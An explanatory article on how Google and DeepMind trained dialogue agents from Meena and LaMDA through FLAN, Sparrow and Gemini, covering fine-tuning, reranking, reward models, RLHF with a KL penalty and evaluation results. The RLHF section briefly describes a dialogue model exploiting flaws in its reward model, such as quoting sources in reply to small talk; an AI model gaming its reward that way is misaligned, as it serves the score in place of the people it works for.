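# How Google and DeepMind trained their dialogue agents, from Meena and LaMDA to Gemini

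## Background: training a dialogue agent at Google

A dialogue agent, or chatbot, is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Google and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, have built dialogue agents on large language models since 2020, at first separately and since 2023 as one organisation. Their systems include Meena, LaMDA, Sparrow, Bard and the Gemini family. Each began as a model trained to predict text. For the systems after Meena, the developers added post-training, which is all the later training that makes the model behave as an assistant. Most of it relies on people's judgements of what makes a good reply.

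### From predicting text to answering a question

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. To write, the program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually comes next in a large body of text more probable. The largest version of Google's LaMDA has 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA* that they pretrained it on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text, using 1,024 of Google's own chips for almost 58 days.

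A pretrained model may not answer a question it is given. Thoppilan and colleagues use the example "How old is Rafael Nadal?" On the web, this question might be followed by another question in a quiz, a joke on a fan forum, or his age at the time in an old interview. A pretrained model can continue in any of these ways, because each is plausible text. Even if it replies with an age, that age may be years out of date. A larger model memorises more facts, but it can't memorise changes that happen after its training text was collected. The reply may also be offensive, because pretraining only teaches the model to match its source text, which contains both safe and unsafe examples.

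The easiest remedy is a prompt. For DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, started from the pretrained model Chinchilla and put a hand-written sample conversation between a "User" and an "Agent" before the real one. After such a sample, the most probable continuation of the Nadal question is a reply from the Agent. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model's knowledge is no more recent and a determined user can still lead it astray.

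Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does change the parameters. The developers collect prompts with example responses and continue training the model on them, usually counting only its errors on the response. One example might pair the Nadal question with "He is 35 years old", which was true when the LaMDA paper appeared. After training on thousands of such pairs, the model tends to answer questions directly, whatever text comes before them. SFT on many kinds of task, all phrased as instructions, is called instruction tuning.

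The examples can come from existing dialogue. The LaMDA team took 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, scored them automatically for safety and quality, and kept the best 800,000. DeepMind fine-tuned one version of Sparrow on responses that raters had preferred and on conversations in which the model had broken no rules.

SFT can also teach a procedure. Google's crowdworkers, people paid by the task, looked up the claims in LaMDA's drafts and rewrote the drafts to fit what they found. The team then trained the model to imitate them. In the paper's example, the model drafts a sentence about Rafael Nadal's age, "He is 31 years old right now". It then writes a search query, receives the age 35 from a search tool and corrects the sentence. Because the model has learned to look up the age, it can still give the right answer after Nadal's next birthday, when a memorised "35"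 would be wrong.

### Scoring and reranking

SFT gives a model examples of good responses, but an example alone doesn't indicate how much worse another response would have been. Developers need ratings for that, and a way to extend a limited number of ratings to unrated responses.

A discriminator predicts how people would rate a response. LaMDA generates responses and also acts as its own discriminator. Some of its fine-tuning examples consist of a conversation, a response, the name of a quality such as "sensible" or "unsafe", and a rating of 1 or 0 based on crowdworkers' labels. These examples train LaMDA to predict only the rating. After LaMDA generates a candidate reply, the program adds the name of a quality and checks the probability the model gives to the desired rating. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply.

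A developer who has a discriminator can use it to improve replies without changing how the model generates them. The program samples several responses and shows only the one with the highest score, a method known as reranking or best-of-n. Suppose the candidates for the Nadal question are "I don't know", "He plays tennis" and "He is 35 years old". All three are harmless and make sense, but only the last answers the question, so a good discriminator should put it first. LaMDA drops candidates whose predicted safety is too low and then ranks the rest by quality. Reranking can only choose from the responses the model sampled, so if every candidate gives the wrong age, the user will still see a wrong age.

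A reward model likewise learns from human judgements to score responses, but its score serves as a target for the dialogue model to maximise. Often the judgements are comparisons. Sparrow's raters saw several possible replies and picked the best, which spares them from deciding whether a reply deserves, say, a 6 or a 7. The DeepMind team then trained a reward model whose scores reproduce those choices. For two responses with scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the second is

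1 / (1 + e^−(r₂ − r₁))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Discriminators and reward models differ more in how they are used than in how they are built. Sparrow has a second reward model that estimates the probability that the agent has broken a given rule, much as LaMDA's discriminator estimates safety. The DeepMind team used this model both to rerank replies and to train the agent.

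### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the dialogue model. The dialogue model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the dialogue model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. This repeats many times without a person rating each new response. The developers can then collect new ratings of the improved model's responses and run the cycle again.

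If raters like answers that come with a source, RLHF makes such answers to the Nadal question more frequent, while reranking can only pick one out if the model happens to generate it. Glaese and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary. RLHF needs extra computation only during training, while reranking needs it for every reply, since the program has to generate and score several candidates to show one.

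The reward model is the weak point because it is only an estimate built from a finite set of ratings. If it has learned from questions like Nadal's age to give quoted sources a high score, a dialogue model trained to maximize that score without restraint may start quoting sources in reply to "How are you?". The dialogue model may also settle on a single high-scoring response, which the Sparrow team set out to prevent.

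Their safeguard, a common one in RLHF, is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In its basic form, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

where β (beta) is a number that the developers choose. To compute the KL divergence, take each possible response, divide its probability under the tuned model by its probability under the starting model, take the natural logarithm, and average the results using the tuned model's probabilities as weights. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart.

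Suppose the Nadal question has only two possible answers. The plain answer, "He is 35", has a reward of 1, and the same answer with a source has a reward of 2. The starting model gives the plain answer 90% of the time and the sourced answer 10% of the time. With β = 1, three possible outcomes of training compare as follows.

| Share of sourced answers | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus β × KL |
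|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 1.10 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| 23% | 1.23 | 0.07 | 1.16 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

If only the reward counted, the model should always give the sourced answer. With the penalty included, always giving it is the worst of the three outcomes, and the best possible share of sourced answers is about 23%. In general, the best probability for each answer is its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so the best share of sourced answers rises to 86% when β is 0.25 and to 100% when β is zero.

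The penalty measures only distance, so it limits real improvements as much as it limits exploitation of flaws in the reward model. The choice of β therefore depends on how much the developers trust the reward model.

### Two organisations and their merger

Google's work on these methods came from two research groups. The engineer Jeff Dean co-founded Google Brain, a unit within Google Research, in 2011. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and continued to run it from London after Google bought it for roughly $650 million in 2014, according to Qazinform's *Alphabet reshuffles AI leadership as Hassabis takes new role*. Google Research and Brain produced the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, the instruction-tuned model FLAN and the language model PaLM. DeepMind produced the language models Gopher and Chinchilla and used them to build Sparrow and GopherCite, which supports its answers with quotations.

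Four pretrained models from this period served as starting points for later work:

- LaMDA's pretrained network (Google), with 137 billion parameters, which was also the base for FLAN.
- Gopher (DeepMind, 2021), with 280 billion parameters.
- Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022), with 70 billion parameters, which outperformed Gopher after training on about four times as much text.
- PaLM (Google, 2022), with 540 billion parameters, whose successor PaLM 2 later powered Bard.

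The LaMDA and Sparrow teams knew each other's work but trained their agents differently. Glaese and colleagues point out that LaMDA used supervised learning and ranking without reinforcement learning, and that its raters scored each response individually, while Sparrow's raters compared several.

On 20 April 2023, a month after opening Bard to the public, Google merged DeepMind and the Brain team into a single unit called Google DeepMind. Hassabis (2023) announced the merger to his staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* and became the unit's chief executive. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis explained in *Google DeepMind* that Dean would become Google's chief scientist and that his first project would be a series of "powerful, multimodal AI models", which handle images or sound as well as text. Pichai promised faster progress. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up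 in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind.

The rest of Google Research stayed separate, but in April 2024 Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that its remaining model-building teams would move to Google DeepMind. Its Responsible AI teams would move too, to be closer to where the models were made. The team behind the Gemini app followed in October 2024. Google's *The AI opportunity* gave more efficient post-training and better feedback between the app and the models as reasons for that move.

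Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. On 5 August 2026, he and Pichai announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, would lead Google DeepMind and oversee both Gemini's development and the Gemini app. Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president, as Google's *Featured authors* page confirms, and Google DeepMind no longer has a chief executive. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, wrote that the change followed a run of model delays and prominent departures, though Qazinform noted that Alphabet did not say what had prompted it.

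Some of those who left had built the early chatbots. Noam Shazeer and Quoc Le both co-wrote the LaMDA paper. Shazeer joined OpenAI in June 2026, and Le left with Dean to start a new company. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu both co-wrote the Sparrow paper.

### The systems in order

The dates below are those of the first paper or public release. For its larger Gemini models, Google has not published parameter counts.

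| Date | System | Base model and size | Main training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Meena (Google) | Its own network, 2.6 billion parameters | Text prediction on conversations alone |
| September 2021 | FLAN (Google) | LaMDA's pretrained network, 137 billion | Example answers to tasks phrased as instructions |
| January 2022 | LaMDA (Google) | Its own network, up to 137 billion | Crowdworkers' ratings and their corrections of drafts |
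| March 2022 | GopherCite (DeepMind) | Gopher, 280 billion | Raters' preferences between answers with quoted evidence |
| September 2022 | Sparrow (DeepMind) | Chinchilla, 70 billion | Raters' preferences and their judgements of rule-breaking |
| March 2023 | Bard (Google) | A smaller LaMDA, later PaLM 2; sizes unpublished | Human feedback |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 (Google DeepMind) | Gemini; only the small Nano versions have published sizes, 1.8 and 3.25 billion | Example responses, then RLHF |
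| February 2024 | Gemma (Google DeepMind) | Gemma, 2 and 7 billion in the first release | Example responses, then RLHF |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 (Google DeepMind) | Gemini; size unpublished | Example responses and reinforcement learning, partly on answers that a program can check |

Gemini 3 followed in November 2025. In autumn 2026 Google released four more versions, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, which differ in speed and in their capacity for research tasks, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*.

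## Meena and LaMDA, Google's first large chatbots

Google designed Meena and LaMDA to chat about any subject. Meena was trained only to predict the next token of a conversation, while LaMDA also learned from crowdworkers' ratings and corrections. Romal Thoppilan, Quoc Le and several others worked on both systems, and the LaMDA team kept Meena's measure of quality and added to it. Comparing the two systems' results therefore gives a fair idea of how well text prediction works alone and how much the ratings added.

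### How Google scored conversation

Most questions in open conversation have no single right answer, so researchers can't grade a chatbot against an answer key. For Meena, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, proposed the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA). Crowdworkers first decide whether a reply makes sense in its context. A reply that is confusing, illogical or at odds with something said earlier fails. If the reply passes, they decide whether it is specific to that context. The score is a simple average:

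SSA = (% of replies that are sensible + % of replies that are specific) / 2

If a user writes "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" is sensible, but it gets 0 for specificity because it would fit hundreds of other conversations. The reply "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" gets 1.

The Meena team measured specificity because a chatbot can avoid mistakes by saying very little. To demonstrate this, they wrote GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, more than for some large dialogue models. They found none specific, so its SSA, the average of the two percentages, is only 35%. Google's *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (2020) noted that chatbots of the time gave such replies much more often than people do, because one vague sentence covers many possible inputs.

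The team ran two tests. In the static test, every chatbot continued the same 1,477 short conversations, each one to three turns long. This allows a direct comparison, but the result depends on which conversations the researchers picked. In the interactive test, people chatted freely with each bot for at least 14 turns, and raters labelled everything the bot wrote. People scored 82% on the static test and 86% on the interactive one. Because people also give vague replies such as "That's nice", nobody should expect a chatbot to reach 100%.

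### Meena's results

Meena has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. To answer, it samples several complete replies independently and returns the one to which it assigns the highest probability. The usual alternative was beam search, which builds a reply word by word and keeps only the most probable partial sentences at each step. When the team tried both methods on the question "Why do you like the ocean?", beam search returned repetitive replies, while sampling returned more varied ones with more content. Both methods choose a reply using only the network's probabilities, without any human judgment of the reply.

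Meena was trained only to lower perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a reply has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/4 and 1/9, the geometric mean is 1/6 and the perplexity is 6. Meena's best version reached a perplexity of 10.2, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

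A computer can calculate perplexity in moments, whereas SSA requires paid raters, so Adiwardana and colleagues checked whether perplexity could substitute for SSA. Across different versions of Meena, SSA rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. A straight line accounted for 93% or 94% of the variation in SSA, depending on the test (R² = 0.93 or 0.94). The researchers suggested that a chatbot might reach the human score of 86% if developers could lower perplexity further.

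Their own results give some reason for doubt. The version with the best perplexity scored 72% in the interactive test. The team then changed how it sampled replies and added a rule against replies that repeat earlier turns, which raised the score to 79%, compared with 56% for Cleverbot and Mitsuku, the best existing chatbots in the comparison. The program gained those seven points by choosing better among the replies the network could already write, without the network getting any better at predicting text. The correlation also comes from versions of a single system, so it doesn't show that perplexity would correctly rank chatbots that were built differently.

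SSA also leaves out a lot, including humour and empathy, which "Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot" mentions. It doesn't measure harm either, and a reply can make sense and fit its context while being harmful to the reader.

### What LaMDA's raters judged

LaMDA had about 50 times as many parameters as Meena and was trained on nearly 40 times as many words. Only half of its pretraining text was dialogue from public forums, and the rest included Wikipedia, general web pages and programming sites. Thoppilan and colleagues also trained smaller versions, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, to separate the effect of size from the effect of the ratings. Google later opened LaMDA to a limited public trial.

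The LaMDA team first extended Meena's measure because, as models improved, it found that a reply could be sensible and specific but still poor. Asked how to throw a ball, a chatbot might explain that you pick it up and then throw it. A better reply would describe holding the ball firmly and swinging the arm. The team called the missing quality interestingness. Raters mark a reply as interesting if it would catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it is witty, unexpected or insightful. When in doubt, they mark it as not interesting. The team says it wanted interesting replies for their own sake, not to keep users talking.

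For the quality ratings, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, each 14 to 30 turns long. Five other crowdworkers labelled each reply, and a reply needed three votes to count as sensible, specific or interesting. They judged these qualities in that order, and a reply that failed one automatically failed the rest.

The paper gives two sizes for this dataset, 121,000 turns in the text and 61,000 in a summary table, without explaining the difference. The smaller figure would mean fewer than ten turns per conversation, below the stated minimum of 14. It is almost exactly half the larger one, so it may count only LaMDA's turns.

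The safety ratings required the team to decide what counts as unsafe. They wrote a list of rules, which they call safety objectives, in three groups:

- Avoid creating risks of harm. This rules out instructions for violence, but also tax advice, claims about health and the promotion of alcohol or gambling.
- Avoid unjust effects on people, particularly those who face discrimination. The rules cover slurs and stereotypes, along with any claim that one group is superior to another.
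- Avoid misinformation that could cause harm, and opinions likely to provoke strong disagreement, such as support for a political party.

Participants then held 8,000 conversations with a version of LaMDA that had no safety filter. Some conversations could be about anything, some were about sensitive topics, and in others the participants tried to provoke LaMDA into breaking the rules. Three crowdworkers judged each reply, and a reply counted as safe only if at least two of them cleared it on every objective. Of the 48,348 labelled replies, 41,810 (about 86%) were safe. The crowdworkers flagged 5,570 for harm, 2,560 for bias and 1,260 for misinformation, with some replies in more than one category.

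All these judgements went into a single safety score. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a key limitation, because it prevents weighting some objectives more than others or treating serious violations differently from mild ones. DeepMind's Sparrow, by contrast, separately estimates the risk of breaking each rule.

### One model that writes and rates

LaMDA learned to write replies and to rate them from the same kind of data, namely plain strings of text. A writing example looks like this:

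"What's up? RESPONSE not much."

The word RESPONSE marks where the reply starts, and training counts only the model's errors on "not much". A rating example adds the name of a quality and a digit:

"What's up? RESPONSE not much. SENSIBLE 1"

This training counts only the error on the final digit. The same exchange can also end in "INTERESTING 0" or "UNSAFE 0". To rate a new reply, the program uses the probability LaMDA assigns to "1" after SENSIBLE, or to "0" after UNSAFE.

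These probabilities decide which reply the user sees. The program first drops every candidate whose predicted safety is below a threshold, then ranks the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose a user has written "I love Eurovision" and LaMDA has sampled four replies. The probabilities below and the safety threshold of 0.80 are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
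|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Me too." | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| "Me too. I love Eurovision songs." | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 3.89 |
| "I won it once, with a song about soup." | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 3.85 |
| "Everyone who watches it is an idiot." | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 4.29 |

The insult has the highest score, but the program has already removed it for safety. Of the other three, the reply about Eurovision songs narrowly beats the one about soup. If all three qualities had equal weight, the soup reply would win by 2.45 to 2.03. The triple weight on sensibleness lowers the ranking of replies that are striking but odd. The team chose this weight because it worked well across their measures. Ranking by probability alone, as Meena does, would probably have favoured "Me too", since short stock replies are common in real conversations.

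The ratings also changed the candidate replies LaMDA generates, because the team fine-tuned it on 800,000 turns of dialogue that the same discriminators had selected. No crowdworker had to read those turns. After this step, more of the sampled candidates are good, which eases the main weakness of reranking. But a mistake in the discriminators now affects both the choice of training text and the choice of reply.

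The human-labelled data came to less than 0.001% of the pretraining data. Fine-tuning the largest model took 36 hours on 64 chips, roughly a six-hundredth of the chip time used for pretraining.

### Looking up claims

Quality and safety ratings don't directly address replies that sound right but are false, so the team defined a measure called groundedness. Among replies that make claims about the outside world, groundedness is the percentage whose claims are supported by an authoritative source. Informativeness is the number of these supported replies as a percentage of all replies, including those that make no claims. Among replies that make explicit claims, citation accuracy is the percentage that give the web address of a source, excluding well-known facts such as the number of legs on a horse.

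If 60 of 100 replies make claims and a source supports the claims in 45 of them, groundedness is 75% (45 of 60) and informativeness is 45% (45 of 100). A model could raise its groundedness by making fewer and safer claims, much as GenericBot raised its sensibleness, but its informativeness would fall.

Some claims did not have to be checked against a source. LaMDA often improvises a persona, and there is no source for a remark like "I baked three cakes last week." The team also exempted any claim that three crowdworkers already knew to be true, treating it as common knowledge.

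Google trained LaMDA on crowdworkers' corrections of its drafts. The crowdworkers checked claims with a set of tools and added web addresses when they used the open web. This produced 4,000 conversations totaling 40,000 turns. In another 1,000 conversations, crowdworkers marked LaMDA's own queries and rewrites as correct or incorrect.

The toolset (TS) consists of a calculator, a translator and a search system. The program sends each query to all three and joins their results. For example, the calculator returns "7856" for the query "135+7721". A tool that can't interpret a query returns nothing.

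LaMDA learned two tasks from the crowdworkers' corrections. In the first, it takes the conversation and its own draft reply as input and generates a query. In the second, it also takes the search result and generates either another query or a final reply. Output that begins with "TS" goes to the tools, and output that begins with "User" goes to the user. LaMDA repeats the second task until it generates a final reply or reaches a maximum number of queries.

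Thoppilan and colleagues illustrate the loop with a conversation in which one of them asked about the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne:

1. LaMDA's draft praises her work and adds that she was one of the artists who inspired the painter Joan Miró. This sounds plausible, but the authors point out that Miró's active years ended in the late 1960s, before Gascoigne held her first solo exhibition.
2. LaMDA sends the query "Miró and Gascoigne". The search system returns a snippet from an Australian gallery's website, which says that she first exhibited late in life and has nothing about Miró.
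3. LaMDA sends the same query again and this time receives the second-ranked snippet. It describes her as a practitioner of ikebana, Japanese flower arrangement, before she turned to sculpture.
4. LaMDA writes a final reply for the user. It keeps the enthusiastic tone, drops Miró, mentions the flower arranging and links to the gallery's page.

Neither snippet contradicted the claim about Miró. LaMDA replaced it because the search had found no support for it, just as the crowdworkers had replaced claims they couldn't verify. This is a sensible policy for a chatbot, though it also removes true claims when the search system misses the evidence.

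### What size and ratings each contributed

The table gives the percentage of replies that met each standard. "Pretrained" models had no fine-tuning. The "quality and safety" row shows the largest model after it learned from those two kinds of rating but before it learned to use the tools. The LaMDA rows show models with both kinds of training.

| Version | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded | Informative |
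|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 2 billion | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 | 29.2 |
| Pretrained, 8 billion | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 87.5 | 47.1 | 29.5 |
| Pretrained, 137 billion | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| Quality and safety, 137 billion | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 | 50.5 |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 | 41.8 |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 | 93.5 | 64.6 | 50.2 |
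| LaMDA, 137 billion | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 | 62.3 |

LaMDA's quality scores come from the same 1,477 conversations as Meena's static test. Making the pretrained model almost 70 times larger added only 3.6 points of sensibleness. Fine-tuning the largest model raised the score another 12.1 points, to 92.3%. The LaMDA paper estimates that a pretrained model might have to be several orders of magnitude larger than LaMDA to do as well without ratings.

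LaMDA's results bear on the Meena team's hope that better text prediction would be enough. By Meena's formula, the largest pretrained model has an SSA of 65% and the finished LaMDA 86%, while people had scored 82% on these conversations in the Meena study. The two studies used different raters, so the comparison with people is rough. The change of raters can't explain the gain from fine-tuning, though, because both model scores come from the LaMDA study.

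Size did even less for safety. The team tested LaMDA on 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model. The smallest pretrained model gave safe replies 84.8% of the time and the largest 88.0%, while the smallest fine-tuned model reached 93.8%. The team expected size alone to help little, because a larger pretrained model still only matches its source text, including the unsafe parts. They also write that size significantly improves safety when combined with fine-tuning, but the figures give little support for this. The share of unsafe replies fell by about a fifth from the smallest to the largest fine-tuned model, from 6.2% to 4.8%, and by nearly the same proportion among the pretrained models.

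Groundedness is the exception. It clearly improved with model size, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more obscure facts. LaMDA's final score is 73.2%, so about a quarter of its replies with factual claims still contained something raters couldn't trace to a source. Its citation accuracy is 65%.

Groundedness rose 15 points from 57.9%, and ten of those points came from the quality and safety training, before LaMDA learned to use the search tools. The paper doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that the rating instructions told raters to mark a factually wrong reply as not making sense, so the discriminator for sensibleness may have learned to reject some false claims. The tools did more for informativeness, which rose by almost 12 points after LaMDA learned to use them. LaMDA also made claims more often. The share of replies that contained claims, calculated by dividing informativeness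 by groundedness, rose from about 74% to 85%.

### Where LaMDA still failed

A supported claim can still be wrong if its source is wrong, and a citation can make a nonsensical answer look credible. In one published conversation, a user asked how many apples remain if you have 184,624 and give 18,371 to Ben. LaMDA answered 164,292; the correct answer is 166,253. When the user reworded the question slightly, LaMDA answered that 6 apples were left and linked to a homework website. It had a calculator and had just added a nine-digit and a seven-digit number correctly, but here it first had to turn the word problem into a calculation. The LaMDA paper says that progress on groundedness was limited to simple questions of fact.

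Another user asked when Yuri Gagarin landed on the Moon. LaMDA replied, citing a source, that he had gone into space in 1961 and that there was no evidence he had reached the Moon. A few turns later, the user asked what Gagarin had collected in space, and LaMDA said he had brought back Moon rocks.

The safety training had gaps as well, and a model with an average score of 95.2% could still give bad advice on an important question. When a user wrote about feeling depressed and asked what to do, the pretrained model suggested a walk, a book, a call to a friend and, finally, a psychiatrist. The fine-tuned model recommended watching stand-up comedy until the feeling passed. The LaMDA paper includes this example in a table meant to show the benefits of fine-tuning, with a warning that some of the improved replies are still problematic.

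The team also tried LaMDA in specific roles. It answered questions as Mount Everest after a single opening message in which it introduced itself as the mountain, and it acted as a music recommender after a few sample turns. Crowdworkers judged whether its replies were in character and whether they were helpful. A reply counted as helpful only if its information was both correct and useful.

| Role | Helpful, pretrained | Helpful, LaMDA | In character, pretrained | In character, LaMDA |
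|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | 18% | 65% | 85% | 91% |
| Music recommender | 31% | 57% | 84% | 89% |

Both the pretrained and fine-tuned LaMDA models could play a role from the prompt alone. When the pretrained model played Mount Everest and was asked for its height, it replied that the user was probably not worthy of that information, which was in character but unhelpful. Fine-tuning mostly improved the content of the answers. Even so, about 30% of the fine-tuned model's replies as Everest included facts that the crowdworkers couldn't trace to a source, and the music recommender gave a broken link in about 7% of its replies.

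### The crowdworkers as a human standard

To compare LaMDA with people, the team asked crowdworkers to answer samples of the same test questions. It told them to be safe, sensible, specific, interesting, grounded and informative, and to use any search tools they needed. Other crowdworkers then rated these answers by the same method used for LaMDA's. LaMDA came close to the human score on several measures and beat it on interestingness, but remained far behind on safety and groundedness. It was more informative than people without search tools, but much less informative than people who had them.

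Thoppilan and colleagues question how much it means to match the crowdworkers. They note that the workers had little training and no financial reason to write well, and that being very interesting is hard work for small pay. LaMDA beat them on interestingness with only 25.7% of its replies marked as interesting. A fairer conclusion would be that LaMDA can be more interesting than someone paid to write replies. The comparison doesn't show whether it is more interesting than a person talking to a friend. The same doubt makes the remaining gaps on safety and groundedness look worse, because LaMDA fell short of an undemanding standard on both.

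The ratings that trained LaMDA also came from a narrow group. All the participants were in the United States, and over half of those who held the safety conversations and answered a survey were between 25 and 34. Google's researchers wrote the safety objectives for American society and say that other cultures would need different ones. They didn't examine how the raters disagreed. Because a label needed two votes out of three, a reply that one rater found offensive and two found acceptable went into the training data as safe, with no record of the objection.

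## FLAN and instruction tuning

Google paid crowdworkers for the ratings and corrections used to train LaMDA. Another group at Google Research trained the same pretrained network on existing data. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 labelled datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis and rewrote them as instructions. They called the resulting model FLAN, for Finetuned Language Net, and used it to test whether training on many kinds of instruction helps a model follow kinds it has never seen.

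### From dataset to instruction

A network trained only to predict text follows instructions badly. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, the pretrained LaMDA network continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Users had to phrase a task as text that might appear on the web. Bosma and Wei (2021), in *Introducing FLAN*, give the example of an unfinished sentence about a film review, which the model completes with "positive" or "negative". They point out that this method requires careful wording and works for only some tasks.

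In FLAN's training data, the task is instead worded the way one person might put it to another. The table shows an item from CommitmentBank, a dataset for testing whether a model can judge if a statement follows from a passage.

| Part of the item | In the dataset | In FLAN's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | A transcript in which a woman talks about riding an exercise bike, ending "I can't say that I really enjoy it" | The same transcript |
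| Statement | "she really enjoys it" | "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that 'she really enjoys it'?" |
| Possible answers | Three category labels | A written list: "Yes", "No" and "It's impossible to say" |
| Correct answer | The label for "not entailed" | "No" |

The researchers wrote ten such templates for each dataset, and a program picked one at random for each item. Up to three of the ten reversed the task. For a dataset of film reviews, for instance, a reversed template asks the model to write a review. Without the list of possible answers, a model may spread its probability over the many ways to say "yes" and make "no" look more likely than it should.

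Some datasets were far larger than others, so the team used at most 30,000 items from each and limited large datasets' share of the mixture. The training took about 60 hours on 128 chip cores and used less than 2% as many steps as pretraining. Every item came with its correct answer, so nobody had to rate replies.

### Testing on unseen kinds of task

To test whether FLAN could follow new kinds of instruction, the team sorted its datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and held out a whole cluster at a time. CommitmentBank, for example, is one of seven datasets about whether one text follows from another. A model trained on the other six would probably do well on it, so the team removed all seven from training before testing FLAN on CommitmentBank. They also removed the datasets about paraphrases, since recognising a paraphrase is a similar skill. Each cluster they tested required a separately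 trained model, so FLAN's published scores come from several models.

The main comparison was with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt also includes some solved examples. Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and beat few-shot GPT-3 on 10. The table gives some of the zero-shot scores, with FLAN's averaged over its templates. They are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, where BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

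| Dataset and task | Pretrained LaMDA | GPT-3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one text follow from another? | 73.3 | 63.5 | 78.3 |
| ANLI, second round: a harder version of the same task | 39.9 | 35.4 | 43.9 |
| OpenbookQA: science questions with four options | 41.8 | 57.6 | 77.4 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 7.2 | 21.2 | 35.5 |
| Winogrande: choose the right ending for a sentence | 68.3 | 70.2 | 67.3 |

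The count of 20 slightly overstates FLAN's performance because, for each dataset, the team used the template that had done best on a small set of labelled items, which someone with a new task would not have. A template's wording could matter a lot. On CommitmentBank, the standard deviation between templates was almost 15 points, although that test has only 56 items. The team also looked for test items in the pretraining text and found no evidence that the overlap had substantially affected the results.

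Instruction tuning added almost nothing on tasks such as Winogrande, where the model has to finish a sentence, because text prediction had already trained it to do that. FLAN beat the pretrained network on only three of seven datasets of this type. On ReCoRD, where the task is to fill in the missing name in a news story, it scored 67.8% against GPT-3's 90.2%. FLAN also failed at some very simple requests. It couldn't return the second word of a sentence, and when a user asked for an answer in Danish, it translated the question into Danish.

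### Instructions, variety and model size

A good part of FLAN's gain comes from the instructions themselves, rather than from training on many tasks. To test this, Wei and colleagues trained one version on bare inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. It averaged 37.3 on four held-out task clusters, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. Another version, given the dataset's name before each input, averaged about 47.

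Average scores on held-out task clusters also rose as the team added training clusters, except when it added sentiment analysis, and did not appear to level off at seven. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one added almost 10%. Extra templates made hardly any difference, which surprised the researchers, who had written ten per dataset to keep the model from depending on a particular wording.

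The team tuned models of five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. The two largest clearly improved on unseen tasks, but the three with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse. The paper suggests that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

### Flan-PaLM and chain of thought

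In October 2022, Hyung Won Chung and other Google researchers applied the method to PaLM and to T5, an older and much smaller Google model, producing Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5. The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the new training mixture contained 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets and that the largest Flan-PaLM beat PaLM by 9.4% on average.

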